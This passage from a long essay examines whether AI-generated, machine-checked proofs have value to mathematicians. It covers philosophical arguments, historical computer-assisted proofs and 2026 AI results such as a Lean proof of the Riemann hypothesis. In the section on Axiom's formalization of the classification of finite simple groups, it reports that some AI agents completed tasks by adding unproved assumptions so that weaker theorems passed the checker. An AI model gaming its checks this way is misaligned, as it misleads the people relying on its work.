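On their account, a proof has epistemic value only if the theorem interests mathematicians in some area and they learn something from it that bears on their goals. A theorem may fail this test because it is trivial. For example, a proof assistant can confirm that 4,871 + 2,630 = 7,501, but nobody learns anything from the proof. A theorem may also fail because it concerns structures with no connection to the rest of mathematics, such as a system of rules made up at random.

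Pantsar (2024), in *Theorem proving in artificial neural networks*, pointed out that an automated prover of a few years ago could list a million theorems from a set of axioms, hardly any of which would interest a human mathematician. A proof checker can't pick out the interesting ones, because it checks only whether a statement follows from the assumptions (*Flood and Harvest*, 2026). The problem is much less serious for the famous results of 2026, because people had wanted to know the answers for decades before any machine found them.

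Weatherall and Wolfson anticipate the objection that every proof is interesting to somebody. An old joke "proves" that every whole number is interesting, because the smallest uninteresting one would be interesting for that very reason. Any correct proof might likewise have some unusual feature, or some use inside a computer. They reply that their claim concerns the goals mathematicians actually have, and that writing out the sentences a formal system allows is not one of those goals.

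A proof also has to help people understand the structures they study. It should show why the theorem is true by connecting the theorem to results readers already understand and accept. Weatherall and Wolfson conclude that a proof no human mathematician can understand does not contribute to what mathematicians are doing.

They go further and argue that most of the value lies outside the finished proof. People working on a problem also formulate definitions, make conjectures and develop techniques, and the definitions can matter more than the proof. Weatherall and Wolfson quote the geometer Yuri Manin, who thought readers are more troubled by not knowing what an author means than by not seeing whether the author is right.

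Pelc imagined a system in which journals required a formal proof with every paper, a program checked it, and a central archive gave each theorem an identification number for later authors to cite. Readers could trust every theorem in the archive, but they would learn no new ideas or techniques from it. Pelc did not think anyone could build such a system, because nobody knew whether the formal proofs would be short enough to write down. Mathlib and the AI-written proofs of 2026 come fairly close to it and have made his doubt about length outdated, but his point about learning doesn't depend on that doubt.

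### Poincaré's mistakes

The claim that correctness is not even necessary sounds less plausible, and Weatherall and Wolfson qualify it. They give no example of an accepted proof that nobody could formalize, and they doubt that one exists. But if mathematicians did accept a result that no known formal system could handle, Weatherall and Wolfson expect that logicians would be excited and design a new system for it, and that hardly anyone would conclude the result was wrong.

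They do argue that no single formal system can serve as the test of a proof. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Gerhard Gentzen therefore had to use an assumption that arithmetic cannot prove when he proved that arithmetic is consistent. Logicians value his proof even though it cannot be formalized in the system it is about.

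Their more striking evidence comes from arguments that were wrong. In 1895 Henri Poincaré published *Analysis Situs*, the paper that founded algebraic topology, which studies shapes by attaching algebraic quantities to them. The paper had so many errors that he wrote five supplements to it. One mistake was his claim that any three-dimensional space with the same homology as a sphere, meaning roughly the same number of holes in each dimension, must be a sphere.

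Poincaré later found a counterexample, now called the dodecahedral space. One way to make it is to glue each face of a solid dodecahedron to the opposite face after a tenth of a turn. The result has the homology of a sphere but, unlike a sphere, contains loops that cannot be shrunk to a point within the space. Poincaré therefore asked whether a closed three-dimensional space in which every loop can be shrunk to a point must be a sphere, and this became the Poincaré conjecture.

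Weatherall and Wolfson trace a century of topology back to Poincaré's mistake. Stephen Smale proved the analogue of the Poincaré conjecture in five or more dimensions, and Michael Freedman proved it in four. Thurston's geometrization conjecture, which includes Poincaré's original question, led to Grigory Perelman's proof. By their count, this work earned three Fields Medals, plus a fourth that Perelman declined along with a million-dollar prize. Their other examples include Lev Pontrjagin's wrong calculation of 1938, which led to a standard tool of modern topology, and Gottlob Frege's failed attempt to derive arithmetic from logic, which set off decades of work on the foundations of mathematics.

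These errors had enormous influence, but the dodecahedral space also shows how much correctness mattered. Poincaré's false claim became fruitful once he had a correct counterexample to it. If everyone had kept believing the claim, there would have been no Poincaré conjecture. Weatherall and Wolfson accept that mathematicians ultimately need correct arguments, but they argue that mistakes are part of how people arrive at them, and that the value lies in that process.

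A machine's failed proofs can be valuable under the same conditions. Ryu got useful steps from ChatGPT's incorrect proofs, but only because he could tell where each one went wrong.

### What formal correctness is for

If correctness doesn't make proofs valuable, we still need to explain why nearly all accepted proofs seem to be formalizable. Weatherall and Wolfson argue that logicians designed formal systems to fit the arguments mathematicians were already using. On this view, formal logic models mathematical reasoning much as an engineer's equations model a bridge. The equations can show where a design is weak, but they do not hold the bridge up. Similarly, having a formal version is not what makes a proof good.

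Avigad makes a similar point in *Mathematics and language* (2015), where he calls the languages of proof assistants informative models of informal mathematical language. He and his critics disagree mainly about whether these models also set the standard for informal mathematics.

Weatherall and Wolfson add that mathematicians hardly ever settle a dispute by formalizing the disputed proof, and that a formal proof is generally not what justifies belief in a theorem. This was a fair description of the past, but it does not fit Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified before anyone could have understood it. For theorems like this one, the formal proof is what justifies belief, and any understanding has to come afterwards.

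Weatherall and Wolfson admit that someone can hold the Standard View and still agree with most of their argument. Avigad, for example, defends formal proof as the standard of correctness, but in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026) he describes one finished formalization as "close to worthless" on its own. A team of mathematicians had been working for nearly two years on a formal proof of Viazovska's sphere-packing theorem when a company used its AI agent to complete it. Nobody had doubted the theorem. The team had wanted to understand it better and to build libraries for later work.

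Avigad's remark supports Weatherall and Wolfson on the value of understanding, but it applies less well to new theorems. A formal proof of something everyone already believed adds almost no knowledge of what is true, whereas the first proof of an open conjecture adds a good deal.

### No value, or less value?

Weatherall and Wolfson conclude that AI does not contribute to mathematics merely by generating correct proofs. They do not object to software that helps people prove theorems they care about, provided that people ask the questions and can learn from the answers. In their view, a machine-generated text can also stimulate a mathematician who reads it, but the contribution is then what the mathematician does in response, and the text itself is "essentially sterile".

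They also concede that merely knowing a theorem to be true can be valuable because of its role in proving other theorems, which is hard to reconcile with so strong a conclusion. For example, every prime number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 is a sum of two squares: 5 = 2² + 1², 13 = 3² + 2² and 17 = 4² + 1². People understand this theorem well, but suppose that its only proof were a Lean file nobody had read. Anyone who knew that the product of two sums of two squares is also a sum of two squares could still deduce that every product of such primes is a sum of two squares. For instance, 5 × 13 × 17 = 1,105 = 33² + 4².

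That person would understand why the result for products follows from the result for primes, but would take the result for primes on trust. Without the unread file, they would know only that the result for products holds if the result for primes does. So the file has added to what people know and can prove, and they understand part of what it added.

Weatherall and Wolfson could say that the value here comes from the person who made the deduction. But the same is true of the theorems that mathematicians often cite without having studied the proofs. Pantsar, drawing on the philosopher Tyler Burge, points out that no mathematician understands the proofs of all known theorems. Most people accept Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem because they trust the specialists who have examined it.

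Some people do understand Wiles's proof, however, so they can explain it, adapt it and answer questions about it. If nobody understands a machine's proof, people can only cite the theorem. This is a good reason to value an opaque proof less than a readable one, perhaps much less, but not to consider it worthless unless nobody ever uses the theorem.

The stronger conclusion seems largely built into the definitions, as in Thurston's circular definition of mathematics. Weatherall and Wolfson define epistemic value by the goals of mathematical practice, take that practice to be a human one, and name understanding as one of its main goals, though they leave "understanding" undefined. It follows almost immediately that a proof no human understands has no epistemic value.

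There is a strong case that mathematicians want more than truth. The evidence includes the testimony of leading mathematicians, the effort that people put into definitions, the history of fruitful errors, and the habit of re-proving known theorems. But this evidence doesn't show that mathematicians regard truth alone as worthless. Those who look for a better proof of a theorem usually care about the theorem, and they already know from the bad proof that it holds.

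### The lone genius and the wrong reasons

A reviewer of the paper raised an apparent counterexample to its argument. Suppose an AI system produces a well-written proof of a difficult conjecture, and a lone genius solves the same problem but never shows anyone the solution. The AI's proof is surely worth more to mathematics, even though only the genius has understood anything. If so, something matters besides what happens in a mathematician's mind.

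Weatherall and Wolfson agree. They reply that mathematics is a group activity, and that the genius who keeps quiet contributes nothing to it. The AI's proof contributes only if it gets people working and thinking the way another mathematician's proof would.

This is a reasonable answer, but it judges every proof by its effect on the community, regardless of who or what wrote it. A readable machine proof that leads people to new ideas would pass this test, while a human proof left unread in a drawer would fail.

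But Weatherall and Wolfson also think that something essential would be missing even if AI systems could choose definitions, pose conjectures, prove them and explain the proofs in a good mathematical style, with little or no help from people. They think the same would hold if such a system could accurately predict which results mathematicians would find interesting. They give two reasons.

One objection is that mathematicians' interests change. They differ from those of a century ago because each generation responds to new ideas and applications, so a system trained on past judgments would be predicting the taste of a fixed group of people. This objection seems the weaker of the two, since developers can update a system and people can keep telling it what interests them. It also assumes that language models predict the next word from frequencies in existing text. Weatherall and Wolfson (2024)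 circulated a draft of the argument in November of that year, before AI systems had solved any famous open problems. The provers of 2026 also get feedback from proof assistants, so their results do not simply reflect what earlier authors wrote.

The other reason would apply even with constant human feedback. A mathematician poses a question because of what they understand, and the answer leads them and their colleagues to further questions. Weatherall and Wolfson say that an AI system would pose its conjectures for the wrong reasons, so its results would not play the right role in this social activity and the system would only simulate the processes of mathematics.

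Mathematicians do not usually judge a contribution by the author's reasons for making it. A theorem counts just the same if its author worked on the problem for prize money or because a supervisor suggested it. Pantsar notes that referees are expected to assess the mathematics, not the thinking that led to it. Private reasons also play no part in the reply about the lone genius, which excludes the genius because of effects on the community. Having relied on effects there, Weatherall and Wolfson cannot easily exclude an AI system because of its proofs' origins when those proofs have excellent effects.

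A more defensible version of the worry is that mathematicians would lose something even if every machine result were a contribution in its own right. Enayat asks what happens when proofs arrive at the touch of a button and there is no group of people to ask "how did you come up with that?". As a student, Thurston learned much of what he knew by asking such questions. An AI system can answer too, but its answer may not describe how it found the proof. And if machines choose most of the problems, fewer people will see how one question leads to another.

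Weatherall and Wolfson are comfortable with some uses of AI that come close to the case that troubles them. They imagine one system that works like a graduate student, trained on one mathematician's style and interests, and another that proves new theorems, then writes textbooks and gives video lectures about them. They think either could help as a good student or teacher does.

### A community of machines

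The social activity in their argument consists of people, but Pantsar suggested that AI provers could eventually become accepted members of the mathematical community. Under the "community approach" that Pantsar defends, mathematicians would examine every proof with the same care whether a person or a machine had produced it, and a referee might not know which. Pantsar was writing before such provers existed and expected their proofs to look much like human ones, so that existing ways of reviewing papers would still work. Those methods could realistically handle a ten-page argument, but not millions of lines of Lean.

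Machines might also form a community among themselves. The agents in large AI systems, such as the roughly 10,000 that worked on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, already share a task and can use one another's lemmas without knowing how they were found, much as human mathematicians do. The agents may also develop methods while searching for a proof, which is where Rav said methods come from. If understanding is the ability to reason with an idea and apply it elsewhere, as Avigad proposes, agents that adapt one another's lemmas have some understanding.

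A team of agents like this still falls short of a research community because it does not develop its own questions. People chose the Navier–Stokes problem, and the agents had a single goal. A team that stops when it has the answer does not explore what else its methods could do. This might change if agents kept their definitions and lemmas from one project to the next and chose new problems based on what they had found in old ones. Their questions would then grow out of earlier answers, which is the feature of human mathematics that Weatherall and Wolfson most want to protect.

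They could still say that this was not mathematics as people practise it, and they require a proof to add to human mathematicians' understanding. But it would be hard to deny that something was advancing. Enayat asks what will happen when AI goes beyond the mathematics that people have digested and builds increasingly on its own results. He compares the possible outcome with Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, in which scientists spend decades studying an ocean that covers a planet and mostly fail to understand it. Human mathematicians might likewise end up studying a body of machine mathematics from outside. Some of them could find this rewarding, but progress in the machines' practice would then be weak evidence of progress in theirs.

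### Runge's universal machine

Vincent Runge, a mathematician at Université Paris-Saclay, would accept this separation and organise mathematics around it. *On AI and Progress in Mathematics* (Runge, 2026) proposes that publications no longer be used to measure mathematical progress. Papers would serve human understanding, and a shared "Mathematical Universal Machine" would measure progress. The mathematical community would govern the machine through an international body.

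The machine has three parts: a trained model, a store of known mathematics, and tools such as Lean. It also has a fixed computing budget *B*. For a theorem *T*, Runge writes *p*(*T* | *B*) for the probability that the machine proves *T* within the budget. The machine's horizon is the set of theorems for which this probability reaches some chosen threshold *p*:

*H*(*B*; *p*) = {*T* : *p*(*T* | *B*) ≥ *p*}

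Suppose the threshold is one half, and the machine proves theorem X in 90% of attempts, Y in 60% and Z in 20%. Its horizon contains X and Y. Then a mathematician publishes a new technique, the operators add it to the machine at the next annual update, and the success rate on Z rises to 70%. The horizon now includes Z, and the mathematician can claim credit for adding it. Runge would also credit contributions that reduce the computing needed to prove theorems already inside the horizon.

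This measure has much in common with Rav's idea of what proofs are for. A new method would extend the horizon a lot, while a bare answer from the oracle would extend it little unless other proofs depended on it. Methods therefore count for more than truths, as Rav wanted, but they count whether or not anyone understands them. By this measure, an unreadable proof can advance mathematics by more than one theorem.

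It also has serious problems, and Runge calls the whole vision speculative. The probability is defined for theorems that people know and the machine does not, so the horizon measures how well the machine rediscovers old results. Testing it would require removing every trace of a theorem from the machine's knowledge, which would be difficult for any widely used theorem. People would also have to choose the test theorems. If they chose trivia, the horizon could grow enormously without the machine finding anything that people cared about. To avoid this, they would have to judge which theorems are interesting, which brings back Weatherall and Wolfson's requirement that results be interesting.

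Runge expects people to go on doing mathematics in two ways, either by directing the machine or by working without it in search of ideas beyond its reach. This depends on the hypothesis that human imagination will keep finding things the machine would have missed. If it doesn't, Runge fears that mathematicians could come to depend on machines as the geographer in Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince* depends on explorers. The geographer never leaves his desk and has to wait for explorers to tell him whether his own planet has oceans.

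Separating progress from understanding would also change what counts as a good paper. Suppose a paper taught a thousand people to understand a theorem that the machine could already prove easily. It would count as no progress on Runge's measure, because the horizon would stay where it was. On Weatherall and Wolfson's view, it could contribute more to mathematics than the machine's original proof.

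## What did mathematicians do with earlier proofs too long to read?

By 2026 mathematicians had half a century of experience with proofs that nobody could read in full. That experience tests DeMillo and Lipton's view that a proof a machine has verified but no human can read is "an intellectual dead end". Mathematicians accepted very long proofs of the four-colour theorem, the Kepler conjecture and the classification of finite simple groups. They did not accept a fourth long proof, of the abc conjecture, although a person wrote all of it.

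### The four-colour theorem

Four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions sharing a border have different colours. Francis Guthrie asked in 1852 whether this was true, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved it in 1976.

Appel and Haken argued by contradiction. Suppose some map needs five colours, and take one with as few regions as possible. This map cannot contain a region with only three neighbours. If it did, we could merge that region into one of its neighbours, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put the region back. Its neighbours use at most three colours, so a fourth is free. Mathematicians call a pattern reducible if an argument of this kind shows that a smallest counterexample cannot contain it. To prove that no counterexample exists, Appel and Haken needed a list of reducible patterns that was also unavoidable, meaning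 that every map contains at least one of them.

Appel and Haken used a method called discharging to show that their list was unavoidable. In a map where exactly three regions meet at every corner, each region gets a charge of 6 minus its number of neighbours, and the charges always add up to 12. On a cube, for example, each of the six faces has four neighbours and so a charge of 2. Appel and Haken wrote rules for moving charge between regions. Moving charge does not change the total, so some region must end up with a positive charge, and the list has to cover every arrangement of surrounding regions in which this can happen.

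Appel and Haken's list had more than 1,800 patterns. Computers took over a thousand hours to show that each was reducible, and the two men and their children checked hundreds of pages of diagrams by hand. Few outsiders tried to repeat this. Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas started to read the proof, soon gave up, and decided it would be easier to find their own. Their version, published in 1997, still needs a computer, but it has 633 patterns and 32 discharging rules, where Appel and Haken had used hundreds of rules. In 2005 Georges Gonthier, working with Benjamin Werner, completed a formal proof based on it in the proof assistant Coq, which checked both the computations and the reasoning. None of these versions gave people the proof they could follow, which Thurston thought was what they had wanted.

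Mathematicians could still use the four-colour theorem without reading its proof. One case of a conjecture by Hugo Hadwiger predicts that five colours are enough to give linked points in a network different colours, unless the network can be reduced to six points that all link to one another by deleting points and links and merging linked points. Robertson, Seymour and Thomas proved this case in 1993. They showed by hand that a smallest counterexample would contain a point whose removal leaves a network that can be drawn on a flat page without crossings. By the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough for that network, and the removed point can take the fifth, so no counterexample exists. The argument needs only the statement of the four-colour theorem, and all three were among those who gave up reading the 1976 proof.

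The method, discharging, spread too, although not mainly through that proof. It is older than 1976, and graph theorists now use it for many colouring problems, usually with few enough rules for a person to check. The shorter 1997 proof also gives a faster procedure for colouring maps. Its running time grows with the square of the number of regions, compared with the fourth power for Appel and Haken's procedure, so a map ten times as large takes about 100 times as long instead of 10,000.

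### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler suggested that no arrangement packs equal balls more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, part of it done with his student Samuel Ferguson. It had about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data.

Hales gave each possible arrangement of balls around a central ball a score, defined so that the conjecture would follow if no arrangement scored higher than the pyramid's. He sorted the arrangements that might score higher into several thousand types. A computer then found upper limits on their scores by solving about 100,000 linear programs, which are problems of finding the largest value a quantity can take under linear constraints.

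The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees to Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture. After four years their leader, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99% certain that the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The journal published the written part in 2005. Hales had already decided to settle any doubt with a formal proof, which he expected to take 20 years. He and 21 collaborators finished it in August 2014.

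The project made the proof somewhat easier to understand. Hales reorganised the whole argument and published it as a book, using Christian Marchal's simpler way of dividing up space. The collaborators also found and corrected errors in the original text. But by Hales's own standard, the project can succeed without anyone following the calculations. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) says that what matters to him is the consistency of mathematics and its reliability in support of science.

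The Kepler conjecture has had fewer consequences than the four-colour theorem, perhaps because few other theorems depended on it. Hales and Sean McLaughlin used the same approach to settle a related question about the smallest cell that can surround a ball in a packing. The next major advance, Viazovska's proof in eight dimensions, used a different method. Her argument was readable, and it led to the 24-dimensional case within a week. Readability may help explain why her proof led to further progress so quickly when Hales's did not, but the two cases also differ mathematically. Her method works because dimensions 8 and 24 have exceptionally symmetrical packings, which three dimensions lacks.

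### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of transformations that we can combine and undo, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups break down into simple groups, which do not break down further. The cube's rotations break down into simple groups of sizes 2, 2, 2 and 3. The 60 rotations of a regular dodecahedron form a simple group, even though 60 has many factors. According to the classification, every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. The largest of these, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

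According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the proof of the classification of finite simple groups takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. One early step, which Walter Feit and John Thompson published in 1963, is 255 pages long. Daniel Gorenstein set out a sixteen-step plan for the rest in 1972 and announced in 1983 that the work was complete. In 1985, Scientific American's *The Enormous Theorem* reported that the solution had stirred interest far beyond the field.

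The proof of the classification of finite simple groups was incomplete because Gorenstein had relied on an unfinished manuscript about one type of group. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap only in 2004, with 1,221 pages. 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026) mentions a further correction in 2008. Aschbacher admitted in 2004 that ten years earlier he had often called the classification a theorem while knowing that, formally, it was not one. In *Big mathematics*, Remmert and Waldecker use the project's history to examine the roles of trust and consensus in mathematics.

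Other mathematicians used the classification before the gap was closed. To prove something about all finite simple groups, mathematicians can now go down the list and check each entry. This is how they showed that every finite simple group contains two elements that can be combined to produce all the others. Aschbacher and Robert Guralnick completed the check for the sporadic groups in 1984. This kind of argument doesn't require understanding why the list is complete. Authors often stated that their results depended on the classification, so readers knew which results would be in doubt if it failed.

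Only a small group worked to understand the proof itself. Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon set out to write a shorter and more unified version. Gorenstein died in 1992, and the first volume appeared in 1994. The others were still partway through when Thomas (2015) wrote *Rewriting the enormous theorem*, and the version was still unfinished in 2023, when ten volumes had come out. In the meantime, Aschbacher, Lyons, Smith and Solomon wrote a 350-page overview, which Scientific American compared to CliffsNotes study guides. They were concerned that the proof might become inaccessible once the few people who knew it had died.

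Some of the methods also spread to other areas, largely through people who had learned them first-hand. Tuna Altınel, Alexandre Borovik and Gregory Cherlin adapted techniques from the classification to a class of infinite groups that logicians study. Aschbacher, hoping in part to simplify the original proof, applied others to fusion systems, which describe how certain elements of a group correspond to one another.

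### Twenty-four days in October

In 2012 a team led by Gonthier finished a formal proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem, a step in the classification of finite simple groups, using a proof language he had developed for the four-colour theorem. Formalizing the 255-page proof took 15 people six years, according to 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*. A contributor to the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), a record of discussions among Lean users, thought it "hopeless" to get humans to formalize the whole classification and proposed it as a standard challenge for AI.

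A team based mainly at Tsinghua University in Beijing took up part of the challenge in January 2026. By August its AI system had re-formalized the Feit–Thompson theorem and formalized three later theorems, in about 994,000 lines of Lean. The longest chain of dependent statements had 458 links. As *FormaTheoria* (2026) explains, the statement of Feit–Thompson needs only basic notions from Mathlib, so a reader can check that it has been formalized correctly far more easily than with the full classification. 韩 quoted team member Zhou Yuan in early September as saying that a complete formal proof was still enormously far away.

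Axiom announced one on 26 October. Its staff had divided the work into 108 milestones and about 380 tasks, which dozens of AI agents claimed, split further and handed on to one another. The agents also built on earlier formal work, including about 1.2 million lines from a project called Qiuzhen-CFSG. According to 机器之心, some agents seemed to finish tasks by adding assumptions that nobody had proved. An agent asked to prove that all groups of some kind have a property might prove it only for those that meet an extra condition, and Lean would accept the weaker theorem. Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that depended on such work.

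The result has 43.1 million lines, or nearly 3,000 for each page of the original. On the project's website, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) provides a map of the proof that lets a researcher trace what each theorem depends on, which used to mean searching through hundreds of papers. The map does not make the argument shorter or easier to grasp. Hariharan (2026), in *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation*, distinguishes verifying a proof, as Axiom has done, from canonising it, which roughly means recasting it in a form that others can build on.

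### The errors in the old proof

Most of the errors found were misprints, mistakes in tables and missing assumptions. Axiom counts 34 more noteworthy departures from the published record. In one, a lemma in Aschbacher and Smith's work stated that two quantities were equal, but the agents found a group for which one was 1 and the other was 2. Changing the equality to an inequality repaired the lemma, but a later step had used the equality, so the team had to extend an earlier argument to cover the affected cases.

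The most serious error was in John Walter's 1986 proof of the unbalanced group theorem. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) defines the terms needed to state it. An involution is an element that undoes itself when applied twice, and its centralizer is the set of elements that commute with it. A subgroup is normal if the larger group can, in effect, be divided by it, and a simple group's only normal subgroups are itself and the one containing only the identity. A group is unbalanced if some involution's centralizer has an odd-sized normal subgroup that does not lie inside any odd-sized normal subgroup of the whole group.

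The rearrangements of seven cards that consist of an even number of swaps form a simple group. Exchanging cards 1 and 2, and also 3 and 4, is an involution in this group. The three rotations of cards 5, 6 and 7, including the one that moves nothing, commute with it and form a normal subgroup of its centralizer. Because the full group is simple and has an even number of elements, its only normal subgroup with an odd number of elements is the identity, so the group is unbalanced. The theorem determines which groups can be unbalanced, and the classification relies on it to show that the list is complete.

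Walter had assumed that a certain operation, applied to groups in a particular family, always leads to groups in the same family. The agents found a case where it does not. The theorem was true, but for forty years mathematicians had used the classification that rested on its faulty proof. The reading, retelling and reuse that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described in 1979 had not caught the mistake, presumably because so few people went back to that part of the proof.

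The repair depended on people who knew the subject. Axiom consulted Lyons and Solomon, and a theory that Solomon had proposed in 1976 supplied the key idea for a new route. The agents then proved a new theorem about groups to complete it. Afterwards, Axiom's mathematicians noticed a shorter route through the older methods that did not need the new theorem. So at least some people understood this part of the classification better after the project, because the formal check had located the problem.

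### A human proof that others could not use

The abc conjecture concerns sums *a* + *b* = *c* of positive whole numbers with no common factor. Let *d* be the product of the different primes that divide *a*, *b* or *c*. Usually *d* is larger than *c*, but for 3 + 125 = 128 the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so *d* is 30. The conjecture states that, for any exponent greater than 1, only finitely many such sums have *c* larger than *d* raised to that exponent. In the example, 128 is larger than 30 to the power 1.4, which is about 117, but smaller than 30 to the power 1.5, which is about 164.

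In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted a claimed proof of the abc conjecture in four papers totalling about 500 pages, written in the language of a theory he had developed largely alone. That November O'Neil (2012) argued in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* that the papers did not yet count as a proof, because someone who claims a proof is responsible for convincing other mathematicians, who are not obliged to work it out for themselves.

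Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week with Mochizuki in 2018 and concluded that one inequality, on which the whole argument depends, did not follow. They argued that Mochizuki's construction treats several copies of the same numbers as distinct, and that matching the copies up consistently leaves the inequality with no useful content. Mochizuki replied that they had simplified away the essential part of the theory. In 2021 the papers were published in a Kyoto journal of which he was chief editor, though he had withdrawn from the editorial process for them. Mochizuki (2025) describes the theory as well established, with five peer-reviewed papers in two journals. Most number theorists outside his circle were not persuaded and did not treat the conjecture as proved.

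The dispute also affected people who took no part in it. Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* describes efforts to bring anabelian geometry, the established field from which Mochizuki's theory grew, out of the shadow of the conflict.

### What spread, and how quickly

Mathematicians could use the four-colour theorem and the classification long before anyone had a readable proof, but they could not rely on Mochizuki's papers. All of these proofs were opaque to almost everyone, so the difference was trust. A theorem is usable as soon as people have good grounds to believe it, and a formal proof supplies those grounds. Formal proofs came 29 years after Appel and Haken's proof, 16 years after Hales's and 43 years after Gorenstein's announcement, but on the first day for some results of 2026. A formal proof still has to be tested, and in mid-November Xena noted that nobody had yet systematically run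 the necessary tests on the Lean code that OpenAI released in October.

DeMillo and Lipton think that such an answer adds little, because a theorem of the form "if the conjecture holds, then..." remains valid whether or not the conjecture is true. But people who used the classification needed the list itself to check its entries one by one, and they wanted to know whether their theorems held without an "if".

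Their claim has more support when it is about methods. Other people learned the techniques in these proofs through shorter arguments and years of work by a few specialists, and much of the rest never reached anyone. The 1997 proof of the four-colour theorem has 633 cases that only a computer has checked. "Dead end" is too strong for proofs that led to new theorems, but learning more than the result from any of them was slow.

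Appel, Haken and Hales knew the strategies of their proofs and could explain them in a lecture, even though nobody could read every case. Proofs that machines find within days may be harder to digest in this respect, because there may be no one who already knows the strategy. In that case, someone has to work it out from the text or by questioning an AI system.

Certainty may also remove a motive for revisiting a proof. Robertson and his colleagues wrote a better proof partly because they could not check the old one, and Hales reorganised his because the referees could not certify it. Doubt about the classification likewise gave people a reason to return to it. A proof checked in Lean leaves no such doubt, so anyone who returns to it must want the explanation for its own sake.

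The earlier cases came years apart, and each could occupy a team for a decade or more. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in one day, and no community could give each of them that much attention. But AI can also speed up the work of understanding proofs. Within weeks of starting on the classification, Axiom's mathematicians and agents had located a forty-year-old error, found a way around it and then found a shorter one. Specialists had already spent decades explaining the subject, though, and two of them were available to help.

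## What has the machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis given mathematicians so far?

Appel, Haken and Hales could explain the strategies of their proofs when they announced them. Levent Alpöge could only partly explain the strategy of his proof of the Riemann hypothesis when he released it on 20 November 2026. He had not yet mastered much of the mathematics it uses and published it only as Lean code, so mathematicians knew that the hypothesis was true before they knew why.

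### What the hypothesis states

The zeta function starts as a sum. Choose a number *s*, raise each whole number to the power *s*, and add up the reciprocals:

ζ(*s*) = 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

At *s* = 2 the total is π²/6, or about 1.645. As Dunn explains in *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (2026), Leonhard Euler found that a product with one factor for each prime gives the same total. The factors for 2, 3, 5 and 7 are 4/3, 9/8, 25/24 and 49/48, which multiply to about 1.595. The factors for larger primes bring the product up to 1.645. Because this sum over every whole number equals a product over only the primes, facts about the function are also facts about primes.

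Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, *a* + *bi*, and ask where it equals zero. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, for well-understood reasons. Every other zero has a real part *a* between 0 and 1. Bernhard Riemann suggested in 1859 that this real part is always ½, which would put all these zeros on a single line. The first of them above the real axis is at about ½ + 14.13*i*.

The zeros control how evenly the primes are spread. Near a large number *t*, about one whole number in ln *t* is prime. Adding up these proportions as far as *x* gives li(*x*), an estimate of the number of primes up to *x*. For one million, the estimate is about 78,628 and the true count is 78,498. Each zero adds a wave to the error, and zeros further to the right add waves that grow faster. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes the hypothesis as giving the best possible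 control over how far the count can differ from its expected value.

Alpöge also proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. These functions are relatives of the zeta function that describe how primes are distributed among classes, such as those ending in 1, 3, 7 and 9.

### A four-page note and 17 million lines

The release consisted of a four-page note and 175,187 Lean files containing about 17 million lines, which Alpöge had produced with Claude. He also had a written version of more than 250,000 pages, whose first theorem opened by noting that a number other than ½ is either larger or smaller than ½. He decided that posting such a text would be inappropriate. He wrote that he meant to understand the argument, give talks about it and write it up properly, and he expected others to simplify it enormously.

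Few people had expected a proof so soon. As Zador recounts in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Terence Tao said on a podcast in October that the problem was still out of reach for AI, and predicted that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. Alpöge released the proof five weeks after the podcast.

The size of the archive made little difference to checking whether it proved the right theorem. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, two short files contain the whole claim. One defines the statements, and the other proves them by citing theorems from the remaining 175,185 files.

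Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled the code on the day of its release, and Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University did so later. Rubinstein, at the University of Waterloo, ran a full check with an AI coding agent and recorded it in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The check confirmed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's kernel accepted all 175,187 files, and the independent checker nanoda accepted the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the result rests.

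By the next day, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran their checkers on this file and declared "full confidence" in the result. The file is inert, so malicious code hidden in the original could not have interfered with the checks.

One manuscript called the proof vacuous because a condition in the proof's archive is trivially true. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) answers this objection with an independent build and an audit of which parts of the code depend on which. Such a condition can make an intermediate lemma worthless, but it cannot weaken the final theorem, whose statement comes from Mathlib. If the proof had needed a stronger lemma, the kernel would have rejected a later step.

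On the same day, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Brian Conrad, Masullo's former supervisor, had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours, several people had used AI models to find problems in it and reported them to Vakil. The draft was an argument in ordinary mathematical prose, but nobody could yet rely on it, whereas anyone could rely on Alpöge's theorem without having read the proof.

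### What knowing the truth delivers

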